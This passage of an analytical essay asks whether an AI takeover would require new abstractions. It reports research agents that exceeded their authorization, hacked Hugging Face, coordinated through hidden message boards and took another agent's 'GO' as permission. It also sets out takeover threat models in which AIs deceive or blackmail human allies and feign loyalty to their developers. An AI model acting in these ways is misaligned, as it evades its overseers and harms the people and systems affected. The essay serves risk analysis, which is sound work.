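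The incident is a problem for Ruthenis's view whether or not the agents formed new abstractions. If they did, at least some current language models can do what he says they cannot. If they did not, systems with a fixed set of abstractions pursued a harmful goal for days, and premise 3 is false.

### Whether the incident was misuse

Misuse requires a person who intends the harm. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the models' actions as an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the tests. No person chose Hugging Face as a target or wanted it attacked, so the incident was an accident.

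Human mistakes contributed to the incident. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and weakened safeguards. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, and in late June the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop a run in which agents were doing the same. But these mistakes were careless and no malicious user was involved, so someone who worried only about misuse would not have looked for this danger.

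Calling this a tool malfunction, like a car's brakes failing, doesn't explain why the agents found a new way to leave messages after their old ones were erased. OpenAI had rebuilt the shared software service in early July, after agents had overloaded it, and the rebuild also erased their messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found the new way to leave messages there.

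Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server," and noted that this did not include Hugging Face. A second did not run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it accepted as permission. A few refused to take part. The agents were therefore acting on requests, but many of these came from other agents.

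### What training and deployment decide

A fixed-repertoire system cannot form new concepts, by definition, but whether it has the other three properties of a tool depends on how developers train it and what they let it do.

Training can make a model more or less likely to pursue a goal by unwanted means. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased, which OpenAI believes began when models trained to cooperate on some tasks started doing so on others. The company now plans to reward agents for recognising an impossible task and stopping, and to train them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. If this works, it will change what the models pursue but not whether they can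 form concepts.

The conditions of use can matter just as much. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the surrounding systems while attempting the same kind of test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Neither changes the abstractions in the model's weights. Stronger isolation and fewer permissions also limit what an agent can do without a request, however persistently it pursues a goal.

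Hidden planning depends on how much a network can work out before it writes anything down. A system that can't form new abstractions could still plan this way, because familiar concepts are as useful for silent planning as for written planning. Training can also make written reasoning less trustworthy if it rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning, according to Wijk and colleagues.

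Developers have a commercial reason to avoid some of these protections. They could build agents that give up quickly and ask permission at every step, but such agents could not have translated Bun in 11 days. Customers value persistence, but that same trait kept agents working on impossible tasks.

A lack of new concepts might still make an agent worse at pursuing its goals, because it could fail when a situation no longer fits the concepts it has. The agents in July often made clumsy mistakes, such as overwriting one another's work and misunderstanding the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face anyway, though winning a conflict with humanity would be far harder.

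## Whether an AI takeover would require new abstractions

The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained control of some servers at one company. In a takeover, AI systems would gain decisive control over all of humanity, including the people who noticed and fought back. According to premise 4, an AI could do this without anyone intending it only if it could form new abstractions. Ruthenis was confident of this in 2023. He is now much less sure, though he still expects current AI designs to fall short.

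### Opponents who adapt

The best reason to think a takeover requires new ideas is that people learn. A system with a fixed repertoire has an advantage until its opponents work out what it does. After that, it loses unless it still has a method they haven't prepared for.

This has already happened in the game of Go. In 2023, the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any professional. He used a trick that researchers had found by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. He slowly surrounded one of KataGo's groups of stones while drawing its moves elsewhere on the board, and it didn't defend the group until too late. A human player would have seen the danger, but KataGo's weights were fixed, so the trick kept working.

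One commenter in Ruthenis's 2026 thread expects something similar with persuasion. AI systems would find many easy victims at first, but people would learn to recognise the approach, and the systems would not keep up. Another commenter thinks that robots could double the economy every year using existing industrial methods, but that AI systems would also need to produce new ideas if they had to do this against human opposition.

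The number of methods an attacker needs depends on how long the conflict lasts. Suppose defenders take a month to recognise a method and block it. A two-year campaign then needs about 24 methods, used one after another, while a three-day campaign needs only one. Combining methods makes the supply last longer, since 50 methods give 19,600 combinations of three. But blocking a method also rules out every combination that includes it, so once defenders have blocked ten of the 50, only 9,880 combinations are left.

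However, defenders often fail to block a method even after they have seen it. For about 30 years, criminals have been sending emails that ask for passwords, and people still reply. Defenders' adaptation therefore makes new ideas important in a long, open conflict with alert opponents, but it matters much less if the conflict ends before most people realise it has begun.

### Keeping to one aim

Gaining control of the world would also take many steps, all toward the same goal. In 2023, Ruthenis thought that people could lose control of an AI only if it ran the whole research cycle by itself. If a person had to interpret each result and choose the next question, research would move at human speed, and the AI could not get ahead of people.

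That explains why an AI with such a research cycle would be dangerous, but systems without one might be dangerous too. People have seized countries without doing any research, and an AI might also gain control through politics, crime or war. It would need to act without human approval, but it might not need to discover anything.

Steven Byrnes suggested a way a takeover could begin. Some users of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, became strongly attached to it, and it changed their preferences. He was not sure that any conceptual advance would be needed to train a similar chatbot that had a hidden agenda and occasionally hinted that its users should do something for it.

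Ruthenis agreed that someone could build such a chatbot. He thought the hard part would be directing those favours towards a distant goal without anyone detecting and stopping it. He expected the result to be a massive cult around an AI. This would be a major disaster, but he thought it would provoke too much opposition to end in extinction. He also thought the public response would be more drastic than he had expected in 2023, because far more people now take the danger seriously.

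Secrecy is hard to maintain on this scale. If each favour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the plan, the chance that the plan is still secret is about 37 percent after 1,000 favours and less than 1 percent after 5,000. The copies of Claude that translated Bun could try again whenever a test failed. An AI attempting a takeover would have no test suite to check halfway through whether the plan was working, and it might get no second chance, because a failed attempt would warn everyone.

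Keeping secrets and sticking to a plan don't require new abstractions. Spies, rebels and criminals have written at length about how to do both, and language models have been trained on much of what they wrote. If models are bad at these things, they may lack practice or judgement rather than the ability to form concepts.

### Speed and numbers

Byrnes also pointed out that a fixed repertoire can be very large. Language models have absorbed almost everything that people had worked out and written down before the models' training ended. No human conspirator has ever known as much about all of law, finance, chemistry, computer security and military history. An AI could therefore use methods that specialists have long known but that are unfamiliar to its targets.

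A large number of AIs might make up for a lack of brilliance in each one. In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computers used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to buy more computers.

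Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some way to stop people from switching them off. The AIs could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment, and have them rent servers and buy property. They could also appear to work for the company that ran them while using its computers for their own plans. Most would behave well, as people do before a revolt, until they had a real chance of winning together.

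People have used nearly all of these methods before. History books and crime reports often describe front companies, bribery, forged records and patient conspiracies. Developing advanced weapons is the part most likely to require invention, but one commenter in Ruthenis's thread saw no strong reason to think it would take an insight as large as relativity or evolution.

However, Karnofsky assumes that the AIs have human-like abilities in research and planning, so they can presumably form new concepts. He argues that AIs would not have to be much cleverer than people to defeat them, but this doesn't imply that AIs unable to form new concepts could do so. He also assumes that the AIs share the aim of overthrowing humanity and coordinate with one another, which Ruthenis thinks would be the hardest part.

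Running more copies of a model also helps less if they all have the same limits. If a step in a plan requires a concept that the model lacks and cannot form, a hundred million copies will fail at that step for the same reason one copy does, however many times they try.

Even if a takeover required new concepts, the copies might not have to form them, because they could get them from people. An AI with money could hire a chemist or a political strategist to solve the problem it was stuck on, without telling them why it wanted the answer. Sumner supplied some of the ideas and much of the judgement for the Bun port, but he knew what the project was for. A hidden project would be harder to run because the AI would have to recognise what it lacked and describe the problem without revealing its purpose.

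### Three conquests as precedents

No one has ever taken over the whole world, so the nearest precedents are smaller. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses his earlier study of three conquests to criticise a model of takeovers that he considers simplistic. On that model, a group needs more power than all its opponents combined, either from the start or because it grows much faster than they do.

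Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque usually commanded about a thousand European soldiers, yet by 1515 he had seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the ports that dominated trade in the Indian Ocean.

These men relied mostly on methods that Europeans already knew. They had steel weapons, horses or ships with cannon, and they exploited quarrels among their opponents. Local allies made up about 98 percent of Cortés's army. Pizarro took a ruler hostage, as Cortés had done.

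Their opponents did adapt. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520. When he returned to besiege it, they planted stakes in the lake to stop his ships and tied captured swords to poles to fight his horses. He still won, with tens of thousands of allies and ordinary European ships that he had built inland. The Mapuche of Chile had more time to adapt. They learned to fight with horses and long pikes, and they kept the Spanish out of most of their territory for more than two centuries. European methods that won a short war could therefore fail when opponents had longer to learn.

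Disease weakens the comparison, because smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed an enormous number of people, including the Aztec ruler, before the final siege. Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Afonso's success. This partly answers the objection, but Afonso took ports and sea routes, not the great states of the Asian interior, and he failed to take Aden.

The three cases are also all successes, but similar expeditions failed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with several hundred men and the same advantages, and only four of the men who marched inland survived. Better technology can sometimes let a small group conquer a large society, but it doesn't guarantee success.

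The conquests are also limited as evidence about premise 4 because the conquerors were people. Cortés used few ideas that were new in history, but he had to make sense of a society that no European had described. He may have formed new concepts of Aztec politics to do so, which a fixed-repertoire system could not do. But an AI would have much less to work out than Cortés did, because its training would cover its opponents' languages, laws, weapons and rivalries in great detail.

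### How Ruthenis changed his mind

In December 2023, Ruthenis wrote that language models of any size should be "totally safe" with respect to human extinction. The accident he ruled out would have been very hard for an AI to cause, because the AI would have started in a data centre with no outside connection.

By October 2025 he was less certain, and described four ways that language models might develop. He compared them to sleepwalkers because he thought they responded to a problem's resemblance to problems from their training rather than to the problem itself. He wondered whether they would ever "wake up", by which he meant become generally intelligent.

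| Ruthenis's scenario | What happens to language models | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| Already awake | They are already generally intelligent and keep improving steadily | 5 percent |
| Impending awakening | They become generally intelligent in a sudden jump | 10 percent |
| Sleepwalking Singularity | They never become generally intelligent, but they automate their own improvement and become extremely capable | 5 percent |
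| Dead to the world | They never become generally intelligent and cannot automate even their own improvement | 80 percent |

The 80 percent also includes versions of the third scenario in which the final system is disappointing and could not kill everyone. He said he would not stand by the exact numbers.

Only the Sleepwalking Singularity contradicts premise 4, because in that scenario a system without general intelligence might defeat humanity. Ruthenis wrote, "I don't know that defeating humanity requires doing anything innovative." He thought familiar kinds of planning and skill might be enough if billions of copies used them at superhuman speed, but on balance he bet that they would not be.

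His 5 percent combines the chance that language models will get that far with the chance that the resulting system could win. If he had given them a 10 percent chance of automating their own improvement without waking up, for example, his 5 percent would imply a 50 percent chance that the resulting system could kill everyone. He did not say how likely he thought that automation was, so we cannot calculate how likely he thought the system was to be able to win. Someone who agrees with him about what such a system could do, but thinks automation much more likely, could be far more worried.

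In the 2026 discussion, Ruthenis repeated that a takeover might not require "true creativity". He thought the main obstacle was that it would require a lot of stored skill in long-term strategy and in noticing when a plan has gone off course. He expected that developers could train some of this skill through simulated contests and very long tasks. The parts that are harder to define have no reliable verifier, so he doubted that reinforcement learning could teach them and suspected it might be making models worse at them.

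This claim differs from premise 4. Stored strategic skill is crystallized intelligence, which a system with a fixed repertoire can have. If Ruthenis is right about the obstacle, language models are safe because current training does not teach them strategy well enough. Better training could then remove that protection without giving them the ability to form concepts.

Several people in the thread disagreed about how long the obstacle would last. One argued that developers could use language models as judges where no exact check is available, and so apply reinforcement learning in many more fields. Another thought that linking several software flaws into a working attack was already uncomfortably similar to strategic planning. A third doubted that models had become much better at planning in general, and thought most of the improvement came from practice in particular fields and from longer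 contexts in which models were less likely to forget their instructions. He also suspected that judging an unfamiliar plan requires building a detailed model of the situation, which may take much the same ability as having a new insight. If so, strategy and concept formation would be harder to separate than Ruthenis's 2026 position suggests.

### What counts as a new idea

Byrnes was the first to point out that Ruthenis had tried to show that language models do not do conceptually new work, but had not shown that causing human extinction requires such work. Byrnes leaned towards thinking that it does, but said he had not thought about it very hard.

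The reader who had called well over 90 percent of his own intellectual work conceptually new was surprised that anyone doubted an AI takeover would require such work. It seemed obvious to him that something as hard as a complete takeover would include conceptually new steps, and he considered new technology and superhuman persuasion clear examples.

This reader may be right about takeover, but his argument gives little reassurance about current systems. His standard for a new abstraction is loose enough to include much of what language models already do, such as when the agents in the Hugging Face incident adapted familiar methods to their message board. Under a higher standard, like the one Ruthenis uses in calling AI proofs "conceptually stale", most ordinary work doesn't require new abstractions, and a takeover might not either.

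The case for premise 4 therefore has to identify a single kind of novelty that current AI systems cannot produce and that a takeover would require. Current systems may be unable to invent a new science, but nobody in the discussion gave a convincing reason to think a takeover would require one.

Byrnes admitted that he found it hard to turn his theory about the limits of language models into predictions. His examples of things they will never do are deliberately extreme, such as founding a company and running it until it makes a billion dollars a year, or creating language, science and the world economy from nothing, as humans did over thousands of years. He thinks creating all of that is far harder than killing everyone, and that building the company may be harder too. He also suspected that any predictions he had written down in 2021 about mathematics and hacking would have done badly.

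A system that couldn't run a successful company might still be able to cause a catastrophe, partly because destroying things is often easier than building them. But this depends on the system's goals. An AI whose goals included surviving would need electricity, spare parts and repairs after getting rid of the people who provided them.

### Three starting positions

How much invention a takeover requires also depends on what the AI controls at the start. A commenter in Ruthenis's thread argued that an AI with no outside connection would need new ideas to kill everyone in a day, but one with almost unsupervised control of many countries' weapons, robots, factories and biological laboratories could kill billions of people in "boring traditional ways" and survive afterwards. An AI with ordinary internet access falls between the two.

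| Starting position | What the AI would still need | Familiar methods it could use | Where it might need new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, able only to exchange text with a few people | A way out, then everything in the next row | Persuading, bribing or deceiving someone with access | Getting past people who know what they are guarding |
| Ordinary internet access | Money, secure computers, human allies and physical power | Hacking, fraud, paid work and front companies | Staying ahead of a worldwide response for months or years |
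| Already running weapons, factories and laboratories | Agreement among enough AI systems, and a way to maintain itself | Orders that the machines already follow | Coordinating secretly with other systems, and replacing human workers |

The isolated system has the most to do. Some of the difficulty comes from the commenter's one-day limit, because a system with years could wait for a tired or sympathetic guard. Getting a guard to break the rules is an old trick, but it would only bring the AI to the second position, and the people in charge might notice and shut it down before it got further. Ruthenis's confidence in 2023 is easiest to justify for an isolated system. Developers cannot assume a system will start out isolated, though, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to have no internet access.

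An AI with internet access is in the position that Karnofsky describes. It can use a very large number of known methods, and its speed and numbers would matter most at this stage. Its opponents would also adapt most at this stage, because police forces, security companies and governments would start to respond once they discovered it. How much the AI needed new ideas would depend on how much power it could build up before it was discovered.

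An AI that already ran weapons, factories and laboratories could skip most of these steps. It would not have to hack drones it already flew, or persuade anyone to give it access to a laboratory it already managed. People would already have designed these machines for it and shown that they worked.

Ruthenis accepted much of this but thought extinction would require two things. People would first have to put AI systems in charge of the machinery, which he guessed would take five years or more. Then every AI system that controlled an important part of it would have to work towards the same result. He thought current models lacked the strategic skill to do that. If they gained control of the machinery without that skill, he expected a global disaster that would leave some people alive and start a war against AI.

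He added that a takeover would require less skill as AI systems controlled more infrastructure and as attack became easier relative to defence. Suppose that 20 AI systems control the most important weapons and industries, and that each has an even chance of joining a takeover attempt. If success requires all 20, the chance that enough will join is about one in a million, but if any five are enough, it is about 99.4 percent. Real systems would not decide independently, especially if many were copies of one model, so agreement could be much more or much less likely than in this example.

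The commenter expects the world to move towards this last position. He notes that the United States and China have agreed not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, but both seem interested in automating the rest of the process of finding and attacking targets. He thinks hidden underground data centres, and robots skilled enough to maintain them, would also be major steps in that direction. Humans would choose each of these steps, which could make a takeover possible without any change in what AI systems can think of.

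### Extinction and lesser disasters

Ruthenis usually writes about extinction, which is more demanding than takeover in one respect, because it requires killing everyone. If a disaster killed 99 percent of humanity, about 80 million people would still be alive. Some would be in remote places, and the survivors would know that something was trying to kill them. Many people have described how to kill large numbers in a war or an epidemic, but no one has had to find and kill the last survivors of a species of intelligent opponents, so new ideas are more likely to be necessary at that stage than at any earlier one.

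Ruthenis thinks hacking by AI could cause a very bad global disaster but could not end the world by itself. Another commenter in his thread leaned towards thinking that new research was necessary for extinction but not for lesser catastrophes. On this view, an AI's inability to form new abstractions would protect humanity from extinction but do little to prevent catastrophes that would still be worse than any war in history.

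*Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026) points out that a catastrophe can be existential without causing extinction. It would be existential if billions of people lived on under the permanent control of AI systems. A disaster from which the survivors could rebuild would not be.

An AI that wanted control would not have to hunt down every survivor, and it could use people who cooperated. It would also have far more precedents, since there have been hundreds of coups and people have analysed in detail how they succeed and fail. One of Ruthenis's critics pointed out that the main story in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, is essentially a political takeover. He thought the AIs in that story used no new strategies, although their developers had changed how they reasoned and learned. He added that individual people had "basically taken over the world many times" with one body and one mind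 each. That is an exaggeration, since no empire has ever covered the world and emperors relied on thousands of capable followers, but their history does show that familiar political methods can help a small group gain a great deal of power.

Keeping control permanently would be harder than gaining it. Past empires have fallen, and an AI with a fixed repertoire would have to govern people who could keep learning and think of things it could not. It could keep them too poor, scattered or closely watched to act on their ideas, as governments have often done, but this is much less certain to work forever than for a decade.

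Smaller disasters might give people time to prepare. The reader who thought takeover obviously required new ideas also expected several accidents on the scale of Chernobyl before any AI could cause extinction, such as a pandemic that someone started with an AI agent's help. He thought these could plausibly change public opinion greatly. But the AIs Karnofsky describes avoid attacks they expect to lose, as most rebels do. If Karnofsky is right, early disasters would come mainly from people misusing AI and from systems that plan badly, and a few years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the more capable systems were safe.

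## Indirect routes to catastrophe

An AI system could contribute to a catastrophe without outwitting humanity, seizing power or carrying out anyone's harmful plan. It might help its developers build a more dangerous successor. It might also do so much of the world's work, so cheaply, that governments and companies no longer needed people enough to serve people's interests.

### Improving AI without new ideas

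Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce still better ones. In July, METR (2026) pointed out that people use the term in very different ways. Some apply it to any feedback of this kind, others only to feedback that makes progress accelerate or that continues without human help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and data centres can improve AI together. No program has to rewrite its own code, and improving one part does not always make the whole system better at research.

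In October 2025, Ruthenis described how language models might do this without any new ideas, by applying the method of retrying with a verifier to AI research. Much of that research has a goal that a computer can measure, such as a lower prediction error or a higher test score. Agents could propose changes to a training program, such as a different mix of data, an extra layer in the network, or larger corrections to the weights. They could train a small model with each change and keep the changes that score better. If an agent got stuck, an automatic check would discard its attempt and start another.

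Small improvements can add up to a large one. Suppose one change in 200 makes training 1 percent more efficient. Agents that test 100,000 changes will find about 500 improvements, which together make training about 145 times as efficient. But this assumes good changes stay equally common. If each success lowers the chance of the next by 1 percent, the same 100,000 tests produce only about 179 improvements, and training becomes about six times as efficient.

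Natural selection shows that a search of this kind can produce an ability that the search lacks. It has no concepts, yet it eventually produced people, who can form them, by preserving variations that helped animals leave offspring. But this took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, and AI companies can test far fewer designs.

### Two kinds of successor

The search might produce a stronger system with the same gap. Ruthenis expects such a system to have a baffling mix of abilities. It might need only hours for a familiar kind of task that would take a person a thousand years, yet still be unable to come up with a new idea. He calls this the Sleepwalking Singularity. The danger would again depend on whether familiar methods are enough to defeat humanity.

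Alternatively, the search might produce a system that forms new abstractions. If that system caused an existential catastrophe, premise 4 would remain literally true, because the system would have the ability that the premise requires. But the conclusion about fixed-repertoire systems would be false, because one of them, without being misused, would have helped to bring about a catastrophe that nobody intended.

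Developers' tests partly determine which successor they get. If familiar concepts can solve every test problem, a design that forms new ones has no advantage, and it might even score lower because it would put effort into concepts it didn't need. Li and Webb's small networks learned abstract roles only when varied training data made shallow solutions fail. Developers might similarly supply one important idea, a test that no fixed set of concepts could pass, and leave the agents to find a design that passes it.

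A faster pace of improvement would not show whether a successor could form new abstractions. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "positive recursive gain" for cases in which a system helps to build a successor that can make an equally large improvement with less work, or achieve more with the same resources. A series of systems that cannot form new abstractions could do this for several generations just by getting quicker at familiar kinds of change, and their limitation would become visible only when those changes ran out.

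Ruthenis has conceded that language models might make quite large design changes. In 2026, a reader asked him whether a model could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He replied that it depended on the starting point, but he thought models would ultimately be able to get there from recurrent networks, the earlier design that transformers replaced. Few inventions have changed AI as much as the transformer, so if recombination can produce it, it is hard to be confident that recombination can't also produce a design that removes the gap.

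### Whether better scores would mean more ability

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automated research in an isolated data centre would raise test scores without producing a system that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they practise. Code is text, so companies have a huge record of programmers doing their work. For most other work they have only descriptions and advice. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help with this, because the records of the work don't exist. Reed compares it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

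Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. Agents that had never negotiated with anyone could not tell whether a simulated negotiation was realistic. Some of the information doesn't exist until real customers, voters or rivals respond to what the AI does. As evidence that scores can mislead, he says that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test.

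Reed argues that the agents would need a varied set of real problems to find out which way of learning was best, even if they only had to invent a better one and the resulting system could learn about business or politics after it left the data centre.

This is the least convincing part of his case. DreamCoder learned to form useful concepts on problems that a computer could check, and it generated many of its own practice problems. Mathematics and programming offer an unlimited supply of such problems. A system that learned to form concepts in those fields would probably be bad at politics at first, but it might form good concepts there once it had some experience. Reed's objection works only if the ability fails to transfer to other fields. Ruthenis also claims that skills learned with verifiers fail to transfer. METR's finding that models improved at checkable tasks but designed useless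 evaluations supports them both, though it concerns current models.

Reed thinks superintelligence is possible, but he expects it to require slow, expensive work in the real economy, which he considers good news. AI companies already sell their models to huge numbers of customers, so his argument suggests that a dangerous successor would take longer to arrive and that outsiders would have more chance to see it coming. In the meantime, misleading scores are also dangerous, because people who believe them may put a system in charge of work it can't do.

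### Where a new design might come from

Steven Byrnes expects the greatest danger to come from a different kind of AI, one that learns and plans more like the human brain. He thinks it will probably kill everyone. He studies how to make it safe, but he is not eager to see it built and compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety.

In June 2026, he added a note to his 2023 essay saying that he regretted using the word "plateau" when discussing the possible future of language models. Each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, so chess programs have not plateaued, but they are not going to take over the world. On the view he was describing, language models might keep getting better at some things while always remaining bad at others, and only an AI that could do those other things would completely change the world.

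Byrnes thinks language models will always be worse than people at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI. He expects them to help as shared programming tools do, without adding much to the thinking. He roughly guesses that the new kind will take 5 to 25 years, though he allows for less or more. If he is right, today's systems will contribute little to the danger. One reader agreed with his description of the models of 2026 but saw a fairly smooth path from them to dangerous AI, which companies might follow within several years.

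Such a path probably exists if small discoveries add up to conceptual ones. The commenter Vladimir Nesov argued that they do, calling the barrier between them "paper-thin". How long it would take depends on how often developers retrain the model. If a concept takes 40 steps, and each step requires the previous one to be in the weights, it would take 20 years with a new model every six months, or about nine months with weekly retraining.

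Automatic retraining would also make "fixed repertoire" a misleading description. Each model's repertoire would still be fixed, but the system of models and training programs would keep adding new abstractions. A developer who judged the danger from a single model would be assessing only part of that system.

Nesov's argument depends on small steps adding up. A search that keeps only immediate improvements will stop at a design that no small change makes better, even if a very different design would be far better. Some ideas are also useless until several parts are in place. Human researchers persist with them because they have reason to expect a benefit later. AI agents could also persist with unpromising ideas, but they would have to judge which ones were worth the effort, and no verifier could check that judgment in advance.

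### How strong the feedback is now

*RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from under 5 percent before the preview release of its programming tool, Claude Code. But research also involves deciding what to try. A more relevant figure is Anthropic's September 2026 statement that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure.

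Automating a large share of research doesn't necessarily make it much faster. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out what it would take for the feedback to sustain itself. They begin with the efficiency of AI methods, meaning how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. Better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In their basic model, with computing power and human effort held constant, progress in efficiency keeps accelerating if

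*a* + *bc* > 1

Here, yearly improvements grow by *a* percent when existing methods become 1 percent more efficient, apart from any help from AI. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. Yearly improvements grow by *b* percent when AI becomes 1 percent more capable, and AI becomes *c* percent more capable when methods become 1 percent more efficient. For example, if *a* is 0.4, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, then *a* + *bc* is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *b* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

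Cunningham and colleagues applied the model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, as their measure of ability. They calculated that the feedback would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared has been 9 percent, though it seems to have been rising. Progress can still speed up without self-sustaining feedback, because companies can hire more people and buy more computers. The result is therefore compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before.

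In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and growth became explosive within six years. This is compatible with the 9 percent estimate, which describes how much AI helps researchers now, because the simulation assumes that AI can do all software research. A system that can't form new abstractions might never be able to do that.

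The parts of the work that AI could not do would increasingly limit progress. Suppose that training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes only one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. It can never become more than twice as efficient unless the other process improves too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts that later fade. They think AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as in running finished models at lower cost, and less in designing new kinds of network. If AI systems need a new kind of network to form new abstractions, progress might be slowest on that problem, even though it is the most important one.

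They also consider the possibility that AI rapidly gets better at improving AI but not at most other useful work, which is close to what Reed expects. But METR did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and said it could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Current measurements would not show whether such an acceleration was leading to a system that forms new abstractions.

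### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control of their future without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve most people fairly well, at least compared with how badly they could. They argue that this is partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people to function.

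Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60 percent of income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave many states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and the officers have families among the people they police.

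Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it gets much of its revenue from something like oil rather than from taxes on its people's work. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and it has less reason to listen to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put every government in this position, because revenue from AI companies' profits would replace taxes on wages.

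This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. A company that kept people in every decision would lose business to faster and cheaper rivals, and a country that refused to automate its army would worry that its neighbours might automate theirs. Young people would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make people even less competitive with AI.

At first, most people might hardly notice a loss. If the economy grew tenfold while the share of income going to wages fell from 60 to 6 percent, workers as a group would earn as much as before, but their smaller share would give businesses much less reason to cater to them. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy, the same wages might no longer pay for food and heating. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between losing influence while remaining comfortable and becoming unable to meet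 basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, would make citizens depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them for revenue. Using the state to control which ideas AI systems spread would create a similar problem, because it would also protect people in one area by giving more power to an institution that depends on them less than it used to.

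If all these institutions stopped serving people and nobody could regain control of them, humanity would permanently lose its ability to shape its future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

### Whether this requires new abstractions

Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance in AI, and without AI systems deliberately causing it. The systems would only have to be good and cheap enough for institutions to prefer them to people. People have long processed tax returns, advised ministers and watched for signs of a protest, and they have described these jobs in detail. A fixed-repertoire system could do much of this work, as premise 2 allows.

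The argument assumes that AI becomes able to do nearly all mental work better than people. If some work required new abstractions, people would still be needed for it, which might preserve some of their influence. How much would depend on how that work was spread among jobs. If it made up 5 percent of all work and every job included a little of it, each worker would be indispensable for about two hours a week, and a general strike would still be effective. If it were concentrated in 5 percent of jobs, a few researchers and designers might become rich and powerful, but everyone else would have almost as little influence as if AI could do everything. Hardly anyone does work as inventive as Ruthenis's test requires, so if only that kind remained, it would preserve the influence of very few people.

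Good wages would not prove that most people were safe. In a simple model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. But the model assumes that AI eventually takes over all tasks. If some tasks stayed permanently out of AI's reach, wages for people who could do them might keep rising.

A lack of judgement in AI systems could even make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues quote Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who expects machine learning to make society better at getting what it can measure. Governments that relied on such systems might reduce reported crime and waiting times while neglecting fairness and freedom, which are harder to measure. Reinforcement learning with verifiers contributes to the same imbalance because it improves AI mainly at tasks with a clear score.

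### Resistance and reversal

If millions of people were losing their jobs and political influence, they would probably resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but not feedback that would limit it. In his view, they leave out political movements and conflict, and treat technology as if it developed by its own logic.

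He points out that people respond to what they believe is happening, often before it happens. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing influence to AI might lead to strikes, new laws or violent conflict long before most people had lost it. Countries might then go in very different directions, and some might reverse course.

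Kulveit and colleagues do consider that people might notice and resist, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Tobacco companies did this for decades. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example also gives some support to Jedlička.

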